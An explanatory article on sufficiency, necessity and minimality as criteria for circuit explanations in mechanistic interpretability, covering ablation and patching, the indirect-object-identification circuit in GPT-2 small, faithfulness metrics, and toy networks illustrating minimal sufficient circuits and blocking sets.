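# Sufficiency as a criterion for faithful explanation of neural network outputs

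## What a circuit is, and what sufficient and necessary mean

Sufficiency is a criterion for judging explanations of a neural network's outputs. Researchers often explain an output by claiming that some small part of the network produced it. The part is sufficient if it still gives that output when the rest of the network is disabled. It is necessary if the output disappears when the part is disabled and everything else is running. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability routinely use both criteria. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Even in very simple networks, a part can pass one test and fail the other.

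### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between input and output, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it does no processing of its own. The layers contain two kinds of component, which read from the stream, compute something, and add the result back in. Attention heads move information from one token position to another,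 while MLP blocks (small, more conventional neural networks) transform the information at each position separately.

Because the components' outputs are summed, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote, whatever the layers in between did. Researchers therefore draw a transformer as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output, not only to those in the next layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Its graph therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as nodes, and about 32,000 edges if each head's three inputs are counted separately. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also use a more detailed graph, by splitting it into individual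 neurons or giving each component a separate node at every token position.

A circuit is a part of this graph proposed as the explanation of some behaviour. Everything outside it is the complement. Some researchers specify a circuit by listing its components, others by listing its connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a set of edges that join the input to the output, so the complement is all the remaining edges.

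Definitions in the literature often include more than this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under that definition, a subgraph that fails the sufficiency test isn't a circuit, so the disputed question of whether a circuit is sufficient is settled by definition. The neutral sense, in which a circuit is any part that somebody has proposed, leaves that question open.

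### Ablation and patching

A circuit can't run on its own because its components need inputs from the rest of the network. To supply substitutes for those inputs, researchers run the whole network and overwrite parts of it as it runs.

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation (the numbers it outputs) so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input, and the choice can change the result considerably. Patching means copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example. We run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation. We then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activation with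 the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Patching and ablation overlap, since patching in a value from an input that lacks the relevant information is one way to ablate. But patching allows more control over what changes. An activation during the Colosseum prompt reflects that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing it removes all of this information, whereas a patch from a matched prompt changes only the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but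 miss any that determine that the answer should be a country. Every circuit found by patching is therefore a circuit for the difference between two sets of inputs.

### The standard test task

Most arguments about sufficiency eventually refer to one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. To their knowledge, it was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model.

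They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 such sentences the mean difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The measure ignores every other word, even though GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. A circuit could therefore match the logit difference perfectly and still get the rest of the distribution wrong.

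The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which form its core chain. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Previous token heads and induction heads also detect the repetition, by another route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the reason is still a guess. Backup name movers do little in normal operation but take over when the regular name movers are ablated.

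Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running in all their experiments. When they say that the circuit performs the task, they mean that 26 heads perform it while every MLP block in the model is running. Ablating the complement likewise means ablating only the other heads. In early tests, disabling all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the task impossible.

### Faithful explanations and faithfulness scores

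The word "faithful" has two meanings in this literature, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the older one, defining faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. A judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account.

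In circuit research, "faithfulness" usually refers to a measurement of outputs. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to find circuits automatically, counts a circuit as faithful if patching away the rest of the model barely changes the model's prediction. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the model. For example, if two sorting programs return identical lists but use different steps, a description of one is behaviourally faithful to the other but not explanatorily faithful.

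A faithful explanation describes the computation that actually produced the answer, and a faithfulness score measures how closely the isolated circuit matches the full network. A high score is evidence that the explanation is faithful, but the strength of that evidence varies from case to case, and sometimes it is misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models where the mechanism was already known. Some candidate circuits scored higher than the known mechanism while reproducing substantially less of the model's behaviour.

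### Keeping a part and removing it

A circuit is sufficient if the model still produces the answer when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A component is necessary if ablating it alone makes the model lose the answer, and a whole circuit is necessary if ablating all of it at once does the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the two tests in nearly these terms: the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour, and removing it should degrade performance. In a real model both are matters of degree, because the logit difference falls by some amount and researchers have to decide how large a fall counts as losing the answer.

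A circuit is sufficient exactly when its complement, taken as a whole, is not necessary, provided the replacement values stay the same. This is because testing either claim means ablating the complement. Testing whether the circuit itself is necessary means ablating the circuit instead, and the result of the first test does not determine the result of this one.

Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" in another sense, which causes confusion. They apply it to activations that restore a behaviour when copied from a good run into a bad one. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", so the activation is sufficient in their sense. But that activation already depends on the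 head's output. If one keeps only the neuron running and ablates the head, the neuron no longer receives the combination and the model loses the answer, so the neuron alone is not a sufficient circuit.

Three toy networks illustrate the difference between keeping a route and removing it. Each has two routes from input to output, r1 and r2. A route contributes 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the network produces the answer if the total reaches a threshold. Ablating a route sets its contribution to 0.

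In networks A and B, both routes fire on a normal input. The threshold is 1 in A and 2 in B.

| Routes left running | Total | Network A (needs 1) | Network B (needs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | 2 | answers | answers |
| r1 only | 1 | answers | no answer |
| r2 only | 1 | answers | no answer |
| neither | 0 | no answer | no answer |

If we keep only r1 in network A, the total is 1 and the network answers, so r1 is a sufficient circuit. If we instead remove only r1, r2 still supplies 1 and the network still answers, so r1 is not necessary. The same holds for r2 by symmetry. Each route is sufficient and neither is necessary, although both fired and contributed. A researcher who ablated the routes one at a time would see no change in the output and conclude that neither contributed to it.

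Network B gives the opposite results for r1. With only r1 running, the total is 1 and the network does not fire, so r1 is not sufficient. With only r1 removed, the total is again 1, so r1 is necessary. The only sufficient circuit is the pair.

In logical terms, A is an OR gate and B is an AND gate, and real transformers seem to contain both. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in language-model circuits by type. They found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that the task needs. They also worked out that a circuit must include every branch of an AND gate, but only one branch of an OR gate, to reproduce the output. For its removal to destroy the output, a circuit must include every branch of an OR gate but only one branch of an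 AND gate. In their third type, the ADDER gate, each branch contributes part of the output, so removing one weakens the output without abolishing it. Much of what researchers see in logit differences looks like this, and whether they call a circuit "sufficient" or "necessary" then depends on the cutoff they choose.

Network C needs a total of 1, as A does, but its second route depends on its first: r2 = 1 − r1. On a normal input r1 fires and r2 is silent, so the total is 1. Route r2 fires only when r1 is silent. In a post on the forum LessWrong about the tests that Wang and colleagues proposed, Niels and Iván describe a network with this structure, in which one node inhibits another that could do the same job. They cite the backup heads of the IOI circuit as a natural case. Anyone who reads C's definition can tell, without running a test, that r1 produced the answer on a normal input.

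## The case for accepting a circuit that reproduces the answer alone

Researchers applied the idea of sufficiency to inputs before they applied it to circuits. They asked which features of an applicant, or which words of a text, would be enough on their own to produce a classifier's decision.

### Sufficient parts of an input

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, strictly define a sufficient reason for the decision of a classifier with yes-or-no features. It is a set of the input's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. In their example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have a high grade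 average. The exam plus the earlier application is one sufficient reason for admitting him, and the exam plus the work experience is another. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason, and the exam is the only such feature for Greg.

Checking such a guarantee means covering every possible value of the other features, which is hopeless for a model that reads whole documents. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses a measurement instead. The explanation here is a rationale, a selection of words from the input, and its score is

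sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class after reading the whole text x, and m(r) is the probability it gives the same class after reading only the rationale r. If a model is 90% sure that a review is positive, and still 85% sure after reading only six words of it, those words score 0.05. Low is good. Some explanations rank the words instead of selecting them, and for those *ERASER* averages the score over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

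The score depends on how a model handles an unusual input, such as six words out of context. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that someone could exploit this by adding a detector that recognises the test's cut-down inputs. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the detector raised a standard explanation method's combined sufficiency and deletion score from 0.16 to 1.00, while the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) stayed at 58.4. Circuit tests have the same weakness, since a network with most of its components ablated is also in a state that it rarely or never reaches by itself.

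### How researchers score a circuit

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by |F(C) − F(M)|, where F(M) is the full model's mean logit difference on IOI sentences and F(C) is the mean when every head outside the circuit is ablated. The 26-head circuit scored 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. Because both terms are averages, errors can cancel. A circuit whose logit difference was 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect score of 0.

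ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search program of Conmy and colleagues, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

D(M ‖ C) = Σ p_M(t) · ln( p_M(t) / p_C(t) ), summed over every token t

The KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's is 0 only if both give every token the same probability. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, and a circuit gives them 70% and 2%. The ratio between the names is 35 in both cases, so the logit differences match. The KL divergence is at least 0.10, because the circuit gives all the other tokens a total of 28%, while the model gives them 49.6%.

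ACDC also uses the divergence to build the circuit. It needs a corrupted version of each prompt, altered so that the behaviour no longer arises. Starting from the full graph, it works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's value with its value on the corrupted prompt. If this raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Conmy and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere, failing at some settings, and on one task the result changed with the order in which it tested the connections.

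Neither of these scores is easy to compare across tasks. A gap of 0.46 is modest when the model's logit difference is 3.56, and ruinous when it is 0.5. Much of the later work therefore uses a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is any performance measure, such as the mean logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and the empty circuit 0.2, the ratio is (3.1 − 0.2) / (3.5 − 0.2) = 2.9 / 3.3, or about 0.88.

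Subtracting the empty circuit's score makes little difference in this case, but it can matter a lot. If the model still scored 2.5 with everything ablated, most of the circuit's 3.1 would not come from the circuit, and the ratio would be only 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60. The ratio can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. A circuit that scored 3.8 in the original example would get 3.6 / 3.3 = 1.09.

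Whether 1.09 is better or worse than 1 depends on what the researcher wants. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that people had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, and others wanted every component that affects the result, including the harmful ones. *MIB* has a separate score for each aim. Let C_k be the circuit that a search method returns when it may keep a fraction k of the connections, and f(C_k) that circuit's ratio:

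CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, so values of f above 1 improve a method's score. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the model worsens the score, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas using ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

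These scores measure how well a search method does across all circuit sizes, which stops researchers from reporting only the size at which their method does best. But circuits with up to 1% of the connections, which are the ones a person might be able to read, make up only 1% of the range of sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds summary scores that give small circuits more weight.

A good average can also hide cases where the circuit is right and the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the circuit's choice among candidate answers with the model's choice, and reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. This seems to be the right standard for an explanation, because a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes is a worse account of the model even though it performs better.

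### Why reproducing the answer might be enough

Even GPT-2 small has far too many connections for anyone to follow, so researchers study a circuit in the model's place. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness justifies this. If the model behaves the same when everything outside the circuit is ablated, researchers at least know that the circuit they are studying can do the task. If the model's behaviour changes, the circuit may not be able to do the task on its own.

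When Hanna and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers often judged a new circuit by its overlap with one already found. The paper shows that overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether the circuit reproduces the model's answer. It examines edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast search method that estimates the effect of replacing each connection's value without making the replacements one by one. EAP bases the estimate on a gradient, which is how steeply the model's error changes as the connection's value starts to move. The estimate goes wrong when the slope is flat at the normal value and steep further on. Their variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the slope at five points between the corrupted input and the normal one.

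EAP's circuits had most of the right components, but some still didn't work. One of the six test tasks was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits failed completely on this task until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided this failure by highly ranking the connection from the input to the first MLP block, because little else functions without it. Comparing component lists gives such a connection no special weight, but running the circuit immediately shows that it is missing.

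Overlap was no better for judging whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country from its capital with the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). Of the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. A single overlap figure can't capture the difference in how well each circuit did on the other's task. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

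The second argument is that a sufficiency test can identify components whose role is hidden from ablation by redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. That result alone would suggest that the heads that copy "Mary" into the output hardly matter. But Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit that kept the name movers and left out both the backup and the negative ones, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1. The name movers can therefore do the copying without the backups. Similarly, Greg's earlier application would have got him in without the work experience, but the exam and the work experience were still enough.

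Finally, researchers can run a sufficient circuit on any prompt, including prompts that nobody had in mind when they found it, and compare its output with the full model's. They can also work out from its parts where the model should fail. The IOI circuit distinguishes the two names by detecting which one occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues expected the model to make errors when both did. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift of the milk, so that both names occurred twice. On prompts like this, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

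This is decent evidence for the explanation, though the faithfulness score was only partly responsible for it. The prediction came from studying what each head does, and the score only indicated that those heads could do most of the task. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

### Circuits that have passed

In 2022, finding a circuit of 26 attention heads that reproduced 87% of a model's performance was a landmark. But each head contains nearly 200,000 weights, so even a circuit that reproduced all of the performance would have left a lot unexplained. Researchers have since found sufficient circuits in larger models, and some sufficient circuits made of parts much smaller than heads.

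Automatic search now does well on IOI, the standard task. Mueller and colleagues report CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.04 for EAP-IG in four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.7 for randomly ranked connections. EAP-IG did less well on the harder half of a set of school science questions, scoring 0.22 in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.74 for random ranking.

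Researchers often fix a performance target and take the smallest circuit that reaches it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of the connections. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the 85% target for circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how models process gender, uses 80%. In its models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a circuit of 10,000 connections is less than 1% of the total, but still far more than anyone can read.

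The smallest circuits come from models that OpenAI researchers trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

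One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. It has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections, each a single weight, so a reader can check how it works weight by weight. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

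Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and applying a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and stray open brackets in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both tricks worked on the full model, not just the circuit, and the dilution trick even worked on ordinary models of similar ability. These predictions are more specific than the IOI one, and it is harder to see how someone would have made them without knowing about the averaging.

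These circuits met a somewhat different standard from the ratio. Gao and colleagues required an average loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. This measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely its outputs match the model's. They also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final logits after removing the rest of the model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way.

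Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small circuits in a model that nobody had trained to have them. They worked directly with the roughly 460,000 neurons inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Many researchers had instead trained additional networks to extract cleaner units, because they assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to make good ones. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with an improved gradient method and tested the top ones on subject–verb agreement. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect faithfulness ratio on sentences not used in the search. Ablating those neurons nearly abolished the behaviour.

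The figure of 200 covers only MLP neurons. The attention heads kept running throughout this test, whereas Wang and colleagues tested heads while the MLP blocks kept running. Each circuit is therefore sufficient given the other type of component, which was left intact. The connections between the neurons were also much less sparse. When Arora and colleagues removed individual connections too, they needed to keep about 100,000 of them for a ratio just above 0.8.

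Some behaviours do not reduce to a small circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, and one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. But the test replaced the other heads' outputs only at the position of the final question, and left those heads running on the examples.

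### What follows from a high score

Suppose a circuit has a ratio of 0.99. Then, on the tested prompts and with the chosen replacement values, the model performs nearly as well on average when the complement provides no information about the particular prompt. This refutes any theory that this performance requires something only the complement computes. It also shows that the circuit's components can work together as a route from input to output, which examining the components individually could not establish.

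A circuit's result is more convincing if random circuits of the same size don't match it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. They also report separate figures for the circuit's accuracy when it runs alone and its KL divergence.

A circuit that matches the model on the test prompts may not match it on others. A faithfulness ratio is an average over a sample, whereas Greg's sufficient reasons hold for every possible applicant who shares the relevant features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) recovers some of that guarantee for image models. It joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and a verification program tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a continuous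 region around the test images. A similar construction covers a continuous range of replacement values. The guarantee matters in practice because some circuits that matched the model on sampled images failed after a tiny change to the input.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In *GKnow*, a circuit found on prompts about gender stereotypes scored higher at inferring gender from a pronoun than the circuit found for that task. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may be equally faithful.

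The most important gap is that faithfulness, as *Slaying the Hydra* puts it, establishes how much performance a circuit can support but not how much the intact model depends on it. Network C from the previous section is an extreme case. Its route r2 is inactive on a normal input, but testing r2 alone means ablating r1. This activates r2, so the network produces the answer and r2 gets a perfect score.

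The complete network also gets a perfect score, because when nothing is ablated, m(C) equals m(M) and the ratio is 1. Adding idle components to a sufficient circuit can leave its score unchanged, so a high ratio is not very informative unless the circuit is also small.

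## The case for accepting only the smallest such circuit

The whole network always reproduces its own answer, so it would count as an explanation of itself if sufficiency were the only requirement. Defenders of the criterion therefore add that the circuit must be minimal, meaning roughly that it contains no unnecessary components. Researchers have at least five versions of this requirement, and even in a network of six components, different circuits qualify under different versions.

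### A test for each component

Wang and colleagues wanted every head in the IOI circuit to make a difference in at least one setting. To test a head v, they chose a set K of other heads in the circuit C, and measured how much performance changed when they ablated v as well as K:

minimality score = |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))|

Here F is the mean logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit with the heads in K also ablated. The head passes if some K gives a high score.

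Because K can be chosen freely, components that duplicate each other can pass the test. In network A from the first section, either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, so ablating only one of them changes nothing. But if K contains r2, ablating r1 takes the total from 1 to 0, so r1 passes. The same argument applies to r2. The test therefore excludes components that never matter but keeps redundant ones. This suited Wang and colleagues, who counted the backup name movers as part of the mechanism, but it means a circuit can pass while being much larger than it needs to be.

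### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality for a sufficient circuit. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it insufficient. It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it insufficient. It is subset-minimal, which is the usual meaning of "minimal sufficient circuit", if removing any set of one or more components makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer components.

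Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and six components:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 is always 0, the output equals x2. Ablating a component sets it to 0, and a circuit is sufficient if it still gives x2 on all four possible inputs.

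Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 are sufficient.

| Sufficient circuits | Number | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| {v1} | 1 | cardinally minimal |
| {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} | 4 | subset-minimal |
| {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5}, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | 3 | locally minimal |
| Any of the above with v6 added | 8 | quasi-minimal |

The last row shows the whole network. Removing v1 breaks it, because the other components cancel to 0, but removing v6 has no effect. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is better because removing any one component breaks it. Without v1 it gives 0, and without just v2 or just v3 it gives x1 ⊕ x2. Yet if we remove v2 and v3 together, v1 alone still gives the right answer. The circuit {v2, v4} gives x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, which neither component gives alone, but it is still twice the size of {v1}.

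Hadad and colleagues present the circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal by their own definition, because removing any one of the five components leaves it insufficient. It also passes Wang and colleagues' test with K empty, even though one of its components would be sufficient alone.

Every sufficient circuit in this network is at least quasi-minimal, but that isn't true in general. In network A, the pair of routes is sufficient but has no breaking point, because each route is sufficient alone.

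### Minimal circuits with nothing in common

A network's minimal circuits may have no components in common, so we cannot always identify the core of the mechanism by looking at where they overlap. In the XOR network, {v1}, {v2, v4} and {v3, v5} are all subset-minimal, and no two of them share a component.

This matters for the term "necessary circuit", which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses in two senses. A figure describes it as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, and the XOR network has no such units. The formal definition is a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. By that definition, {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5} are both necessary circuits. No smaller set qualifies, because a necessary circuit must include v1 and at least one unit from each of the four pairs.

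Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network changes its output, so each is individually necessary, yet none of them is in every minimal sufficient circuit. When we remove v1, the pair {v2, v4} fails to supply x2 only because v3 and v5 are still running and cancel it.

Choosing among a model's inputs can be much simpler. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, examines which inputs one can delete from a fixed system and still recover all its decisions from the rest. If every combination of input values can occur, the only smallest set to keep is the set of individually necessary inputs. If some combinations cannot occur, more than one minimal set can exist. For example, if two hazard sensors always agree, either one is enough.

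Simas demonstrated this with a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from sixteen blocks of an image. On 510 distinct test images, eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction, and five different sets of eleven were sufficient. Across all 4¹⁶ possible combinations of block values, the tree needed fifteen blocks, and only one set of fifteen was sufficient.

The components of a network are more like the sensors that always agree, because they all compute their values from the same input and most combinations of values never arise. The XOR network's six components could take 64 combinations of values, but the four possible inputs produce only four of them. A network can therefore have several minimal circuits. How often language models have several is an empirical question.

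### Removing components one at a time

The obvious way to find a minimal circuit is greedy removal. This starts with the whole network and puts its components in some order, usually from the output backwards. It then removes each component in turn, putting it back only if the rest of the circuit is no longer sufficient. ACDC does essentially this with connections.

One pass may leave removable components in the circuit, because a component that had to stay early on may become removable after later removals. Hadad and colleagues therefore also consider repeating the passes until nothing changes. The result is always locally minimal, since the last pass tested every remaining component and failed to remove any.

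On the XOR network, greedy removal takes out v6 and then stops because removing any other single component breaks the circuit. The search returns {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which is five times the size of the smallest circuit. Repeating the pass or changing the order doesn't help, because the search tests only single removals and reaching a smaller circuit requires removing two components at once.

This problem also arises outside XOR. Hadad and colleagues give a network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs v1 − v2 + v3, where all three components equal x on that range, so the output is x. Removing only v1 or only v3 makes the output 0, and removing only v2 makes it 2x, so greedy removal keeps all three. But v1 and v2 cancel, so v3 alone also gives x. They prove that there are infinitely many networks like this, since one can add any number of cancelling pairs. Something similar could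 happen in a language model, where some heads counteract others, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

### When greedy removal works

Greedy removal is reliable if every circuit that contains a sufficient circuit is also sufficient, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The XOR network violates it at the first step, because {v1} gives x2 but {v1, v2} gives x2 ⊕ x1.

If sufficiency is monotone, a single pass of greedy removal finds a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the pass ends with a circuit C that has a smaller sufficient circuit C′ inside it, and pick a component c that is in C but not in C′. The pass kept c because, when c was tested, the other remaining components were not sufficient without it. But those components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were sufficient, which is a contradiction. C need not be the smallest sufficient circuit in the network,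 since another order of removal might have led to a smaller one.

Whether monotonicity holds depends on the test for sufficiency. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds under a strict test with two conditions. First, the circuit must match the model on every input in some region, whatever values the components outside it take from inputs in that region or a larger one. Second, any mixture of values from different inputs must be one that a single input could produce. If we add a component to a circuit that passes, that component takes its value for the current input, which was already among the replacements tested with the smaller circuit. The test of the smaller circuit therefore already covered every case that the larger one must pass.

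The second condition is demanding, and the XOR network fails it because v2 and v3 are always equal. To see the condition's effect, we can impose it artificially by letting each ablated component take its value from a different input. The circuit {v1} is then no longer sufficient. If v2 takes its value from an input where x1 is 1 and v3 from one where x1 is 0, they don't cancel and the output can be wrong. Any circuit that omits one of the first five components fails in the same way. This leaves only {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} and the whole network as sufficient circuits. Greedy removal returns the same circuit as before, but that circuit is now the smallest sufficient one because we have changed the test for sufficiency. Allowing the mixtures also supplies every combination of values for the first five components, and a single smallest set replaces the five subset-minimal ones, much as in Simas's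 result about inputs.

### Blocking sets

To find the smallest sufficient circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A blocking set includes at least one component from every sufficient circuit, so if we ablate it, no part of what remains is sufficient. Blocking sets are equivalent to necessary circuits as Adolfi and colleagues formally define them.

The smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set. In network A, where either route is enough, the only blocking set is {r1, r2}, so a sufficient circuit needs only one route. In network B, which needs both routes, {r1} and {r2} are each blocking sets, so a sufficient circuit must contain both. Likewise, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit.

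The minimum hitting set problem is to find the smallest set that meets every set in a collection. It is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers often handle it well. The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues first collects all blocking sets of one component, then those of two, and so on. After each round, it finds the smallest set that meets all the blocking sets collected so far. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set, because any sufficient circuit must meet those blocking sets and perhaps others. If the set is sufficient, it is the smallest sufficient circuit and the search ends.

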